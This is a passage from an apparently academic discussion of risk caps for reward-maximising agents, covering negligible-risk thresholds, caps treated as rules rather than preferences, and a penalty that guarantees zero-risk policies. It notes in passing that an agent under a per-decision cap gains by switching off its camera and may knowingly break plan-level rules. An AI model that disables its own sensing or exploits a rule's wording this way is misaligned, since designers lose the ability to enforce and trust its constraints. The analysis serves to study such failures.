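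Martin Smith keeps strict priority but ignores risks below a very small threshold. New evidence can then turn a negligible risk into a serious one. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001. The agent ignores the third outcome. If it then learns that the first will not happen, the probability of the third rises to 0.01, which is above the threshold, so the agent has to take it into account.

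The result can also depend on how finely one describes the outcomes. In another of Smith's examples, one pill in a pile of 10 million is poisoned, the rest cure headaches, and the threshold is one in 5 million. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, every outcome falls below the threshold and is ignored. Smith proposes defining negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be instead of by its probability. Tenenbaum, in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, also seeks an alternative to making moral prohibitions depend on probabilities.

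These objections are more serious for a moral theorist, who needs a principled reason to count acts one at a time, per person or per lifetime, than for an engineer, who can decide what counts as an episode.

### A rule instead of a preference

Perhaps a cap doesn't have to satisfy the axioms, because it isn't a preference. A company that lets employees spend up to $500 without approval wants a limit that is easy to state and check. It doesn't believe that spending $501 is a disaster, and its preferences may be coherent. A regulator could likewise weigh accidents against benefits, conclude that a risk of about 5% is acceptable, and announce a cap because developers can test whether they meet it.

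Bowling and colleagues' axioms also apply when a designer has the preference and sends rewards to a separate agent, so attributing the cap to the designer instead of the agent is not enough to defend it. The defence works only if the cap limits how the agent may pursue a goal and does not express anyone's ranking of outcomes. The reward hypothesis could then be true of goals, but it would not cover everything that designers ask of their agents.

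Lee-Stronach's account of moral constraints supports a similar view. It treats a constraint as a precondition rather than a very heavy weight, so good achieved by doing wrong has little or no value. For a cap, this means reward counts only if the policy respects the cap. That would explain why no amount of reward can justify exceeding the cap. It does not explain why, under a 5% cap, a policy with a 5.1% violation probability should lose all its value when one at 5% keeps all of it.

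The defence clears the designer of incoherence, but an agent that maximises reward under a rule still acts as if it had the capped preference. If the rule applies to each decision separately, the agent still gains by switching off its camera. The agent will still knowingly break a rule that applies to the whole plan in some states. The designer can add further rules, such as a requirement to keep the camera on or a separate limit on the known risk of any single decision, but must first foresee the need for them.

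A coherent agent can also be certain to respect a cap, if the designer accepts a lower reward. If some policy has no risk, the designer can use the penalty that enforces a cap of 0, with δ in place of the smallest non-zero risk:

λ > (R_max − R₀)/δ

A policy with a violation probability above δ then scores less than R_max − λδ, which is less than R₀, the highest expected reward a risk-free policy can earn. The agent therefore prefers the policy that earns R₀ to any that breaks the cap. This is close to Lee-Stronach's theory with an upper limit on the value of doing good. The designer doesn't need to know how dangerous each action is, although the agent does.

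The loss of reward can be large. For the delivery robot, λ has to be above (10 − 6)/0.05 = 80, so the robot always takes the slow route, earning 6 instead of 8. In the example with the bad state, λ has to be above 200. An agent that doesn't know the state then refuses the action and earns 0, whereas the capped agent earned 10. But if it can find out the state first, it earns 9.5 without breaking the rule, so it has a strong reason to keep its camera on.
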